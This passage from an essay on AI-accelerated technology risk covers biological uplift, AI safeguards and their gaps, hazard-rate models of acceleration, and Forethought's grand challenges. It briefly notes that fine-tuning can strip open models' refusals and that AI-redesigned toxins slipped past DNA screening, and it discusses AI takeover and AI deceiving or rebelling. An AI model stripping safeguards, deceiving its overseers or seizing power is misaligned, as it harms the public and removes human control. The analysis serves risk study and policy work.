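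A large gain in laboratory skill need not raise the overall risk in proportion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. The risk would double if, for example, a quarter of it now came from people held back by a lack of skill, and only that quarter rose fivefold (0.25 × 5 + 0.75 = 2). The rest would include accidents and people who already have the skills. A doubling would still be serious, because such an outbreak could kill millions.

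### Safeguards and their weak points

AI companies began to tighten their safeguards in 2025. Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under a stricter security standard, partly because in its own small trials AI helped novices plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a system, in use since June 2026, that passes some risky questions from its most capable public models to a weaker one. Under the current arrangement, described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), everyone can use Fable, and organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos, the same model with fewer restrictions.

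Such filters also block honest scientists. Two months after Fable 5 came out, Anthropic began blocking about 85% fewer biology questions but kept its restrictions on virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). *BioTIER* (2026), a test of refusals, includes both questions that a model should refuse and questions that it should answer.

Filters only work where a company turns them on. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic left its bioweapon filters off for 11 months in one part of its operations, during which contractors had 133 million exchanges with its models. This was probably a small danger compared with an open release, but it happened at a company that had made biological safeguards a priority.

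Open-weight models are a much bigger gap. Anyone can download the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and run the model themselves. Chan and colleagues observe that the developer can then no longer monitor users, withdraw access or check what the model produces. Further training can also remove a model's refusals. Evo's developers excluded viruses that infect people from its training data, but other researchers later restored a modest part of the missing ability through further training. Researchers are developing ways to make such retraining harder, but determined attackers have already partly defeated one of these methods.

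Refusals by closed models mostly delay misuse, because open models may later offer the same capabilities. If a freely available model matches today's best closed one in a year, the world has about a year to install protection that does not depend on the model refusing.

Such protection is most promising at the point where a design becomes a physical thing. Laboratories commonly order custom DNA from specialist suppliers, many of which check orders for dangerous sequences. Pappas notes that these checks are largely voluntary. In 2025, Microsoft researchers found that AI-redesigned versions of toxic proteins could get past the checks, and suppliers quickly updated their software. Chan and colleagues attribute the weakness to screening based on resemblance to known threats, and they recommend also judging what a sequence would do. They also want suppliers to verify customers and share information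 about suspicious orders. Machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory need built-in checks, because no supplier sees those sequences.

Governments could also restrict the data used to train design models. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and Hanke, 2026) proposes five levels of control, with the strictest for the data most likely to give a model dangerous abilities. This is attractive because computing power and code are already widely available, whereas some of the most dangerous data do not exist yet. Controls would do little about data that people have already copied. Berke acknowledges that nobody knows how much a model could infer from less sensitive data, so the boundaries between levels might be in the wrong places.

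### Time for ordinary policy

The evidence suggests that the danger from known biological threats is arriving before transformative AI. AI probably already helps some trained people, and better models will probably help beginners more than the 2025 trial found. For entirely new pathogens, the order is still uncertain. Designing one may require something close to an automated researcher, in which case the danger would arrive at about the same time as the AI that could help manage it.

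This limits what Bostrom's preferred order can achieve. Superintelligence could still come before the most advanced biotechnology, but it can't help until it exists. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, 15 months away, and turning its research into working protection would take longer. Missing that target would delay the protection further.

The same gap is an exception to the compression thesis. Even if later technologies arrive within months of one another, biological risk will probably rise for a few years while people still do most of the research and governments work at their usual speed. That is enough time to make DNA screening compulsory, require safety tests before developers release a powerful design model, and decide who may use the most sensitive data. None of these measures requires better AI than exists today.

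Governments may not use the time. Berke told Pappas that American lawmakers seem to be waiting for a "shocking demonstration" before they act, even though many experts are already concerned. Bettelheim and Owens cite a survey of more than 100 national security experts in which 70% thought AI already makes the development of a biological weapon meaningfully more likely, or will within two to three years.

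## Does moving faster through dangerous technologies raise or lower total risk?

If biological risk rises before AI can help manage it, the world will have good reason to get through that period quickly. But doing so means developing more new technologies each year, any of which could cause its own disaster. Economists compare these effects using a hazard rate, the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet.

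Hazards add up over time. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month that lasts for a year. The cumulative risk is 0.12 and the probability of catastrophe is about 11%. It is a little below 12% because a catastrophe can happen in December only if none happened earlier in the year. In general,

probability of survival = e^(−X), where X = ∫ δ(t) dt

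Here δ(t) is the hazard rate at time t, and X is the cumulative risk, or the area under the hazard curve. X can exceed one because it is not a probability. A cumulative risk of 2 leaves a 13.5% chance of survival. If the hazard settles at any fixed level above zero, X grows without limit and the chance of surviving indefinitely is zero. Long-term survival therefore requires the hazard to keep falling towards zero, fast enough to keep X finite.

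### Why a uniform speed-up lowers state risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with pure state risk. They assume that the hazard depends only on the level of technology, A, which covers protective inventions as well as dangerous ones. The world passes through each level once, so they can add up the risk level by level instead of year by year:

X = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA

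Ȧ is the speed at which technology passes through level A, so 1/Ȧ is the time the world spends there. Doubling the speed at every level halves the time spent at each, and so halves the cumulative risk.

Suppose the world must pass through two dangerous stages of technology before it becomes safe. In this invented example, the first stage lasts 40 years with a hazard of 0.25% a year, and the second lasts 20 years with a hazard of 1.5% a year. Cumulative risk is 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40, and the chance of survival is 67%. If both stages pass ten times faster and the annual hazards stay the same, the stages last four years and two years, cumulative risk is 0.04, and the chance of survival is 96%.

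People living through the fast version might well disagree, because in its fifth year they would face a hazard of 1.5%, compared with 0.25% at the old pace. The acceleration would have made that year more dangerous, but it would also have removed 54 other dangerous years.

The same reasoning makes stopping look very dangerous, because if technology stays at its present level forever, so does the hazard, and catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard might be lower at first, but people would later have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

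They estimate a much smaller benefit from a modest acceleration. They assume that the current hazard is 0.1% a year and that technology leaps forward by ten years today. Cumulative risk then falls by 0.011, which raises the chance of long-term survival from about 65% to 65.7%.

The argument is about whether a catastrophe ever happens, not when. If the hazard never falls towards zero, the chance of surviving forever is zero with or without a temporary acceleration, but accelerating can bring the end closer. A world that stays at a hazard of 0.1% a year lasts 1,000 years on average, while one that moves quickly to technology with a permanent hazard of 1% a year lasts about 100. Somebody who cares mainly about the next few centuries could reasonably prefer the slower world.

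### Does the danger ever end?

Many people who worry about existential risk believe in a "time of perils", a period of high risk that ends once humanity learns to manage its new powers. The chance of surviving it depends heavily on how long it lasts. At a risk of 20% per century, the chance of surviving five centuries is 33%. If a tenfold acceleration shortens the period to 50 years without changing the annual risk at each stage, the chance rises to 89%.

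In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such a high-risk period will end soon. People who think current risk is high usually blame powerful technology. Future technology will be more powerful, so without a further argument, one should expect the risk to keep rising. Thorstad is unconvinced by the usual arguments that risk will fall. Hopes that humanity will become wiser lack detail, and settlements on Mars would offer little protection against a hostile superintelligence.

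Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that as people get richer, they become willing to give up more consumption for safety, because additional consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. The hazard then rises while societies are poor and falls once they are rich. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that some economists see in pollution. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that in Aschenbrenner's earlier model, faster growth can make each year riskier but reduce the number of risky years, because people sooner become rich enough to pay for safety.

 

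In a simulation that starts in 1949, the hazard peaks around 2049 and then falls by roughly 0.4% of its value each year. More than 90% of the remaining risk comes after the peak, spread over centuries, which is why a lasting acceleration would help so much. If growth ran ten times faster and policy kept up, the chance of survival would rise from 65% to at least 96%. Some of these values were chosen to make the illustration clear, so the simulation is not evidence that real danger will be spread out in this way.

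Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner's earlier model made consumption the source of danger, whereas the risks that worry people most come from technology. The 2024 model ties the hazard to technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that it withstands the criticism. Thorstad also objects that the curve assumes governments spend the right amount on safety, and this objection still applies. Safety is a global public good, so each country would prefer the others to pay for it. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system that deflects asteroids away from Earth could deflect one towards it.

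Thorstad deliberately leaves out the argument that AI might end the time of perils by putting a single capable authority in charge of managing risk. This omission matters for a world about to automate research because it leaves open whether the danger ends, and moving quickly through a dangerous period is only worth the risks if a safer one follows.

### Risk from the changes themselves

Transition risk comes from developing a technology rather than from living with it. In the economist Charles Jones's "Russian roulette" model, each new technology is like one pull of the trigger, so speed doesn't change the total risk, and ten pulls in a year are exactly as dangerous as ten in a decade.

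Trammell and Aschenbrenner generalise this by making the hazard proportional to Ȧ^ζ, where the exponent ζ describes how danger rises with speed. Dividing by Ȧ, as before, makes cumulative transition risk scale with Ȧ^(ζ−1). At ζ = 1, speed has no effect on it. Going ten times faster multiplies the risk by about 3.2 if ζ = 1.5 and divides it by about 3.2 if ζ = 0.5.

Nobody has measured ζ, and it surely differs between technologies. It could be below one where a single safeguard covers many experiments. For example, a system that monitors wastewater for new diseases costs the same however many laboratories are working. It could be above one where several accidents need the same inspectors and emergency teams at once, or where two new technologies together create a danger that neither creates alone.

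Good policy can make faster development safer, because once a society is already sacrificing consumption for safety, acceleration gives it a reason to sacrifice more. With the values used in the simulation, acceleration then lowers transition risk unless ζ is above 5. But this result relies on safeguards that cover many experiments at once, and it applies only after such sacrifices begin, around 2049 in the simulation. Until then, the threshold for ζ is still 1.

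### The speed with the lowest total risk

The real world has both kinds of risk. The revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the safest growth rate is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster development increases consumption and reduces risk. A passage reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) adds that the safest rate may be finite if danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, and that it is above zero as long as there is any state risk.

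Suppose, for illustration, that at today's speed a stretch of technology brings a cumulative state risk of 0.20 and a transition risk of 0.02, and that ζ is 2. Moving through it at s times today's speed would then divide the state risk by s and multiply the transition risk by s.

| Speed, relative to today | State risk | Transition risk | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 34% |
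| 1 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 20% |
| 3.2 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 12% |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 20% |
| 30 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 45% |

The safest speed is about three times today's, and going ten times faster is exactly as dangerous as keeping today's speed. Swapping the two starting risks lowers the safest speed to about a third of today's. That is still a positive growth rate, so the 2025 conclusion is compatible with slowing down a great deal.

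The paper's mathematics rules out standing still forever in a world with state risk, but it does not rule out a slower pace or a temporary stop. It therefore does not support the much stronger conclusion drawn by 2PM, a business newsletter, that caution should mean steering technology and never slowing it down. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves warn that their argument is not a case against regulating risky technologies, since strict regulation is one of the main ways growth lowers risk in their model.

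### When only the danger speeds up

Everything so far assumes that protection speeds up along with danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which it does not. The hazard is the product of two factors:

δ(t) = (1 + t)^k × (1 + t)^(−2)

The first factor represents technology, which becomes more dangerous as it advances. The second represents policies and tools that make the world safer over time, regardless of how fast technology moves. Multiplying the two factors adds their exponents, which gives a hazard of (1 + t)^(k−2). For any k below 1, cumulative risk is 1/(1 − k).

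With k = 0.5, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is 13.5%. If technology accelerates so that k = 1.5, while safety improves on its old schedule, the hazard becomes (1 + t)^(−0.5). This still falls over time, but too slowly for cumulative risk to stay finite, so the chance of survival drops to zero.

With k still at 0.5, if both factors run ten times faster, the hazard curve keeps its shape but takes a tenth of the time, so cumulative risk is 0.2. The other rows come from solving the same integral with a smaller speed-up for safety, so comparing them with this case shows how safety affects risk.

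| Technology | Safety | Cumulative risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old speed | Old speed | 2 | 13.5% |
| 10 times faster | 10 times faster | 0.2 | 82% |
| 10 times faster | 5 times faster | 0.51 | 60% |
| 10 times faster | 2 times faster | 1.88 | 15% |
| 10 times faster | Old speed | 5.16 | 0.6% |

The same acceleration of technology can thus raise the chance of survival to 82% or cut it to less than 1%, depending on how much safety speeds up. The break-even safety speed-up is only about 1.9 because safety in this example improves with the square of time, while danger grows with its square root. With k = 0.9, it would be almost 3. These thresholds depend on the chosen exponents and are not estimates of how fast real safeguards must improve.

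Even a twofold speed-up may be hard to achieve. If half the work of protection becomes ten times faster and the other half, such as negotiation and legislation, does not speed up, the work as a whole becomes only 1.8 times faster. In the example with k = 0.5, that is just short of the break-even point, and the chance of survival falls slightly, to 11.5%.

### Asymmetric acceleration

MacAskill and Moorhouse, in their Forethought paper, call this kind of mismatch "asymmetric acceleration". If every process in history sped up equally, the same events would happen in less time. But faster technological progress would not make people think, talk or learn any faster, and many institutions have fixed schedules, so the effect would be like keeping technology at its usual pace and slowing down everything else.

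Their compressed version of 1925 to 2025 illustrates the mismatch. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. From then on, the world has more than one nuclear close call a year. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and John F. Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Vasily Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, has less than an hour to persuade a submarine captain not to fire a nuclear torpedo. One can also picture the century at its normal length, with the same inventions, but with everybody awake for only 100 minutes a day.

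Whether the shorter crisis is more dangerous depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose the real crisis carried a 10% chance of nuclear war. If the danger came only from how long forces were on alert, a crisis a tenth as long would carry about a 1% chance. If it came from a fixed number of decisions, each made as well as before, the chance would still be 10%. If haste doubled each decision's chance of starting a war, the total chance would be about 19%.

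Some testimony supports the last possibility. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that if his side had had to decide within 24 hours, its course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". This is one participant's judgement about one crisis, but he knew which options the group had considered first and later rejected.

Following the Kuznets curve also requires institutions to act quickly when growth is fast. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, once society starts giving up consumption for safety, the share of potential consumption it keeps falls by at least 1.2% a year. With growth ten times faster, that share must fall by at least 12% a year, so within a decade society would have to go from giving up nothing to giving up about 70% of what it could consume. People would still consume more than twice as much as before because the economy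 would have grown so quickly, but it is hard to imagine legislatures making such a change on time.

AI could also speed up protective work, such as designing vaccines or advising officials. Researchers at Forethought expect superintelligent advisers to help significantly but think that human brains and institutional schedules will still hold back good decisions. They argue that rapid progress would bring problems of its own, not that it would be worse than ordinary progress.

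### What is a month of delay worth?

Slowing down only helps if people use the extra time. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) describes using it to learn whether a technology is harmful and to build laws or technical safeguards against the harm. The paper also considers the possibility that harms become more difficult to mitigate as a technology spreads, which would make early delay more valuable than late delay.

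In Gan's scenario for advanced AI, 18 months of development at full speed carry a 75% chance that people permanently lose control, which is a cumulative hazard of 1.386. Half of the hazard comes from running existing models and half from developing stronger ones. Slowing down increases the first part and, by itself, leaves the second unchanged. But safety research reduces both, and each month of it removes 8.3% of all later hazard.

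A 12-month pause at the start cuts the later cumulative risk to 0.493. Waiting adds only 0.018, because the early models are not very dangerous, and the total of 0.511 corresponds to a 40% chance of catastrophe. The 75% and 40% are judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the 8.3% to make the pause produce the 40%, so the scenario is not evidence that a pause would work this well.

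Waiting a month lowers total risk if it removes more later risk than it adds during that month. At the start of the scenario, the wait removes about 0.115 of later risk and adds about 0.002, a ratio of roughly 50 to 1. Safety research could therefore be almost 50 times less productive than Gan assumes, and an early pause would still not raise total risk.

Other dangers barely change this comparison. Thorstad cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, which is less than 0.0002 a month. Waiting a month at the end of the scenario, however, would be disastrous, because running the most advanced model carries a hazard of about 0.6 a month and there is little later risk left to reduce.

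Moving faster therefore lowers total risk if better technology makes the world safer, because less time is spent in danger, but raises it if safety depends on people having time to understand a threat, test a remedy and agree to use it, because they reach the most dangerous technologies less prepared. Automated research would speed up the discovery of both threats and remedies, but it would not by itself speed up agreement. Unless institutions also become much faster, the early years of a compressed sequence are more likely to raise total risk than to lower it.

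## Which challenges of an intelligence explosion can wait for AI help?

If the early years of a compressed sequence are the most dangerous, it matters which preparations people have to make themselves and which they can leave to later AI. The main recent treatment of this question is the Forethought paper by MacAskill and Moorhouse. They consider many developments that arrive at about the same time, whereas Bostrom mostly compared technologies in pairs, such as superintelligence and nanotechnology. They call the most important developments grand challenges, meaning those whose handling strongly affects how well the future goes. Some of these are opportunities, and several are not technologies.

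### Ten grand challenges

- AI takeover: AI systems with goals of their own could disempower humanity.
- Highly destructive technologies: these include engineered viruses, nanotechnology, far larger nuclear arsenals and swarms of tiny armed drones. One lethal drone for each person on Earth could fit in a large aircraft hangar.
- Concentration of power: a country, a company or even one person could use AI to dominate everyone else.
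- Value lock-in: a regime could make its values permanent by relying on AI supporters whose loyalty never changes.
- Digital minds: some AI systems may deserve moral consideration, and nobody knows how to tell which.
- Space: Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's output, so whoever first claims resources elsewhere could outgrow everyone else.
- Competitive pressure: races reward those who take the most risks.
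- Epistemic disruption: AI could greatly improve public reasoning or make people much easier to mislead.
- Abundance: enormous new wealth could benefit everybody or only a few.
- Unknown unknowns: people in 1925 could not have foreseen many of the next century's problems.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the outcomes of the ten challenges to be correlated. For example, AI that improves public reasoning would help with nearly everything else on the list. This makes it more likely that all ten go well than if the outcomes were independent, in which case a 90% chance of success on each would give only a 35% chance of success on all ten. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think that getting the most important challenges right would leave people able to correct other mistakes later.

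### Trade-offs between the challenges

Takeover, concentration of power and digital minds are closely connected. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. An automated army and bureaucracy would remove that check. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a takeover by people could come before a takeover by AI, because AI can seize power more easily if it helps people who already have some.

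This makes some remedies for AI takeover risky. Merging the leading AI projects into one would reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, but it would also give the merged project's leaders an unusually good opportunity to seize power.

Legal rights for AI systems involve a similar trade-off. An AI that can own property and make contracts has a peaceful way to pursue its goals, so it has less reason to deceive people or rebel. But it would also have more resources if it did rebel, and its rights might rule out some methods of controlling it. Political rights are harder still, because one vote per copy would give the most power to whichever AI copied itself fastest.

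### The all-or-nothing view

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against the view that only alignment is worth working on now, which they consider common among people who expect superintelligence. On this view, a misaligned superintelligence would take over and make all other preparation irrelevant, while an aligned one could solve the remaining problems better than people could.

They accept part of this. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, searching for new drugs by hand today brings little benefit beyond the few years until that happens. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) quotes their description of this "tempting plan" to illustrate the optimistic view of AI, but ends the quotation just before they explain where the plan fails.

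One weakness of the all-or-nothing view is that "aligned" can mean either behaving ethically or reliably doing what the AI's controllers want. An AI aligned only in the second sense would help a dictator, while an ethical one might refuse. If a small group seizes a country with the help of moderately capable AI, later superintelligence may be perfectly aligned with that group in the second sense, and nobody else will be able to use it to restore the balance of power.

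The view also assumes that superintelligence arrives before the problems it has to solve. MacAskill and Moorhouse give four reasons why help might come too late.

### When waiting is a mistake

The simplest reason some challenges can't wait for AI help is that they arise before AI can manage them. For example, AI that can distort public debate may well come before AI that can help govern its use.

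The best opportunity to deal with some other challenges comes well before they arrive. Governments are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, which could affect how large their drone armies become. In early 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse also expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. Their source is a discussion paper from the UN's space office, which is better evidence of future talks than of agreement. But any agreement governments do reach could last, since the Outer Space Treaty has stayed effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years.

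Some preparation also takes a long time, however good the advice. Countries can spend years negotiating a treaty. Politicians and chief executives usually stay in their jobs for years, so choices made well before superintelligence arrives will largely determine who is in charge when it does. Those people will need background knowledge they may not have time to acquire once events speed up.

Finally, some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will reach superintelligence first. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it gets there first. Most people would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of all of them.

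A made-up example shows how such an opportunity closes. Suppose each country values a share of the future at the square root of that share, so half the future is worth about 71% as much as all of it. Under the proposed deal, the winner keeps 80% and the loser gets 20%.

| A country's chance of winning | Expected value without the deal | Expected value with the deal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.67 |
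| 70% | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 81% | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.89 |

A country with more than about an 81% chance of winning does better without this deal, although it might still accept one that gives the loser less. The opportunity for a deal starts to shrink as soon as one country is the clear favourite, which could be well before anyone has superintelligence.

Such a deal also has to bind the winner, who will later want to break it. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit this is very difficult, and suggest that AI could help by verifying promises or enforcing treaties. But then the countries would need that AI before the race had a clear favourite. This is probably the least practical of their examples, though the reasoning is sound.

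### Biological weapons, nanotechnology, space and digital minds

The four tests give quite different results for different challenges. The entries below are rough judgements, not scores from the paper.

| Challenge | Arises before capable help? | Opportunity closes early? | Long lead time? | Agreement easier before anyone leads? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes | Partly | Yes | Slightly |
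| Nanotechnology | Probably not | Not obviously | Yes, for inspections and treaties | Possibly |
| Claims in space | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Digital minds | Partly | Yes, for norms | Yes, for laws | Slightly |

Biological weapons are the clearest case for acting now. AI already seems to help some trained people, and protective equipment and systems for detecting outbreaks take time to build. Mirror bacteria, a biological danger that might come later, would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, and natural defences might not work against them. Amodei cites a 2024 report's estimate that scientists could plausibly create them within "one to few decades", and adds that powerful AI might make this much faster. Research on detailed defences might be able to wait, but an agreement not to build mirror bacteria should be easier to reach before anyone has invested heavily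 in them.

Nanotechnology is MacAskill and Moorhouse's main example of a challenge that can mostly wait. They expect it late in the technology explosion and see limited value in preparing now. They still want at least a few people to develop expertise, because nanotechnology could affect other challenges, such as by letting an assembler make drones or other weapons. As they expect, a general assembler will very probably come after automated researchers, but not necessarily long after.

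MacAskill and Moorhouse want rules for space before there is much to divide. One proposal would restrict claims on resources only once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. Governments might accept this easily because it would not restrict them now. Another would require broad international consent for missions beyond the Solar System. Such missions may be much easier than they sound. They estimate that the Sun produces enough energy in under a minute to send a one-kilogram probe towards each of 10 billion galaxies at 99% of the speed of light. If settled star systems are easy to defend, the first claims could last indefinitely.

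Some questions about digital minds can wait, such as how to weigh the interests of a thousand nearly identical copies. But companies are already choosing how their models talk about themselves. Customers may want companions that seem to have feelings, while developers have reasons to train models to deny having any. If developers train models to give either answer regardless of the truth, later researchers will lose a possible source of evidence about whether models have feelings. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest requiring that any sentient AI be able to express its interests freely and accurately, which would help preserve that evidence.

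The moral philosopher MacAskill told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that companies trying to build human-level AI have no vision of how people and trillions of AI beings should live together. He said he had "no clue" either. That is a reason to want AI's help with the philosophy, and to avoid permanent decisions before that help arrives.

### Comparing each challenge with the help available

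The older debate asked whether one technology would come before another. The tests replace this with a separate comparison for each task. A task can wait if

H + L ≤ C

Here H is the date when useful AI help becomes available, L is how long the task takes with that help, and C is the date when the challenge arrives. Bostrom's preference for superintelligence before nanotechnology is a special case that compares only H and C. The formula also includes L, which slow institutions can lengthen.

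Suppose AI can help with defences against nanotechnology from year 0, and assemblers arrive in year 4. With AI's help, designing a defence takes one year, so designers could start as late as year 3. If negotiating an inspection system takes six years even with AI's help, diplomats have to start two years before that help exists. If assemblers arrived in year 20 instead, both tasks could wait for AI's help.

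Compression therefore makes it harder to leave challenges to AI, which casts doubt on the view that nanotechnology can mostly wait. Even if nanotechnology arrives late in a decade-long explosion, it may come only a few years after the first AI capable of helping. The technical work can wait for that help, but some of the diplomacy may have to start earlier.

When useful AI help arrives also depends on who needs it. MacAskill expects companies to hand work to AI quickly and governments to be slower, because of privacy concerns, procurement rules and doubts about legitimacy. A regulator might therefore get useful help a year or two after the companies it regulates. Preparing officials to use AI could close part of this gap, and in a very fast transition even a few months would matter. People can also postpone a challenge. For example, a temporary ban on probes leaving the Solar System would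 give them more time to use superintelligence to decide how to settle other stars.

### How much early work is worthwhile?

*Which questions can't we punt*, a later Forethought essay, applies a stricter rule to research on AI strategy. It recommends that researchers concentrate on decisions that people must make before AI greatly expands the world's capacity for such research. For concreteness, it sets the end of this early period a month or two after that capacity reaches 100 times today's. Its guess is that the period will end in about five years, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 15. It favors postponing many questions about space and AI welfare, two areas that the 2025 paper picked out for early action.

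A commenter on the essay objected that uncertain help reduces the value of early work without removing it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will later do more than 100 times as much work on a question, making today's contribution nearly worthless, and a 50% chance that it will add nothing. Early work then keeps about half its value, or about a tenth if the chance of help is 90%. Since some topics are more than twice as valuable as others, work on a good question about the distant future can still be worth more than work on a mediocre one about next year.

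One of the essay's authors accepted the arithmetic but thought the chance of help could exceed 90% for some questions. The author also pointed out that a world where AI help fails to appear would differ in other ways, so early work should be useful in that world specifically. Another commenter noted that strategy research is almost entirely thinking, whereas building political coalitions and defences against disease involves unavoidable delays.

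Considering specific tasks instead of whole subjects mostly resolves the apparent disagreement about space and digital minds. A theory of how to divide the galaxies can wait for better thinkers, but the wording of an asteroid mining treaty can't if governments are about to sign one. Likewise, a full theory of AI rights can wait longer than a decision about what to train models to say.

### Amodei's version

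Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* also treats several risks together. Amodei imagines 50 million AI geniuses appearing around 2027, able to take ten mental steps for every human one, and asks what a national security adviser should worry about. He lists five concerns: AI with hostile goals, terrorists who use AI to cause destruction, rulers or companies that use it to seize power, economic disruption, and the indirect effects of very rapid progress.

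Amodei also leaves some problems to later AI. He describes taxes, philanthropy and other responses to job losses as ways to gain time until AI can help people restructure markets. He also hopes AI can help anticipate and prevent harms from the indirect effects, which include longer lives, altered human intelligence, brain emulation and a loss of purpose, provided people can trust it and it is not serving an oppressive government. The first three risks are therefore the most urgent, because failing to manage any of them could remove the help needed for the rest.

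Amodei's essay has no section on space or the moral status of AI, but it covers work in far more depth than the Forethought paper. It also describes different trade-offs. Building AI carefully could let authoritarian countries catch up, and the weapons and surveillance that democracies use against those countries could be turned on the democracies' own citizens. Fear of bioterrorism could also lead to a surveillance state. Amodei counts AI companies among those who might seize power, though he ranks them below the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, and other undemocratic countries with large data centres.

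The two works differ most on how much evidence to wait for before acting. Amodei wants to start with laws that make AI companies disclose risks, then add stronger rules as evidence of specific dangers appears. He worries that premature rules would waste effort and provoke a backlash. MacAskill and Moorhouse respond to this kind of caution by comparing preparation to home insurance, which people have to buy before they see signs of a fire.

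The better approach depends on lead times. Waiting for evidence works if there are two years of warning and a law takes one year to pass, but it fails if those numbers are reversed. Amodei is also sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, which several of MacAskill and Moorhouse's proposals need. But he makes an exception for biological weapons, where the case for acting early is also strongest, and thinks the time for targeted laws on them may be near.

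### Is the list too broad to use?

The tests do not shorten the list of challenges much. In their summary, MacAskill and Moorhouse say that all but two of the ten challenges, abundance and unknown unknowns, could involve work that cannot wait. The only things they clearly mark for postponement are nanotechnology and technology for reshaping people's preferences, which are parts of larger challenges.

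Their first reply is that some measures help with many challenges at once, such as getting competent people into important jobs and improving how governments make decisions. Their second is that Forethought has since become more specific. *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* ranks projects roughly by how promising Forethought's researchers find them. The first is an independent organisation to test the character of AI models, including whether they refuse requests appropriately and follow their developers' published principles, which is specific enough for somebody to start work on. The ranking doesn't follow directly from the four tests, though.

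### Does alignment still matter more than everything else?

Greg Colbourn, commenting on Forethought's paper on the EA Forum, argued that it leaves out the decisive consideration, which is that nobody has shown that people can align superintelligence at all. Colbourn puts the chance of AI takeover at about 90% if developers build superintelligence. After a takeover, the other challenges would hardly matter, because most of them assume that people are still in control. Colbourn thinks the only real solution is a worldwide ban on superintelligence until it is safe.

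Moorhouse replied with an example of two people, one who thinks the chance of takeover is 60% and one who thinks it is 1%. If both consider work on takeover and work on the other challenges equally tractable and neglected, the first person values work on takeover 60 times as much as the second does, but still values work on the other challenges about 0.4 times as much (40 ÷ 99). By the same calculation, someone with Colbourn's 90% estimate would value the other work about a tenth as much as the second person does.

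A tenth still matters, especially if very few people work on a problem. But the calculation assumes that work on takeover is no more effective than other work. Colbourn disputes this, arguing that a successful ban would prevent takeover and postpone most of the other challenges.

Moorhouse also compared takeover to a car crash on the way to a wedding, which would ruin the day but doesn't justify spending the whole budget on car safety. Colbourn replied that car crashes are unlikely, and that a better comparison would be a couple about to be separated by a mission to Mars that half the engineers among the guests expect to be fatal. They therefore disagree mostly about how likely takeover is. Just over half of the AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave at least a 10% chance that loss of control over advanced AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment.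 A 10% chance is enough to justify far more work on alignment, but the other challenges would still be more likely than not to matter.

Some of those challenges also affect whether alignment succeeds. An engineered pandemic or a coup before superintelligence could put worse people in charge of superintelligence and leave less time to make it safe. The all-or-nothing view is weakest here because it leaves out how earlier events affect the outcome.

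### What if there is no intelligence explosion?

Colbourn also objected that the paper treats the explosion as inevitable and never mentions a pause. Moorhouse answered that the paper's claims are conditional on an explosion, which the paper calls more likely than not this century. He conceded that it perhaps should have emphasised pausing as an option. The paper does recommend slowing the explosion, and MacAskill repeated that recommendation in the interview.

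Another reply, from the EA Forum post *Preparing despite uncertainty*, is that the challenges will appear in weaker but still dangerous forms even if human-level AI does not arrive this decade. This is convincing for biological weapons, drones and AI surveillance, which involve existing technology or modest improvements to it. It is much less convincing for the settlement of other galaxies. Work on the first group would be worthwhile at almost any speed of AI progress. The case for working on galactic settlement depends heavily on an explosion, unless the work takes as little effort as adding a clause to a treaty that governments are already negotiating.

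## Can steering automated researchers change which technologies come first?

Whether AI help arrives before a danger depends partly on what the first automated researchers work on. Funders have always steered research, but their money has to attract specialists, and a chemist may need years to become a good virologist. An automated researcher could change fields within hours. Anthropic's search for new enzyme systems took less than a day, and the same computers could have been used for software work the day before.

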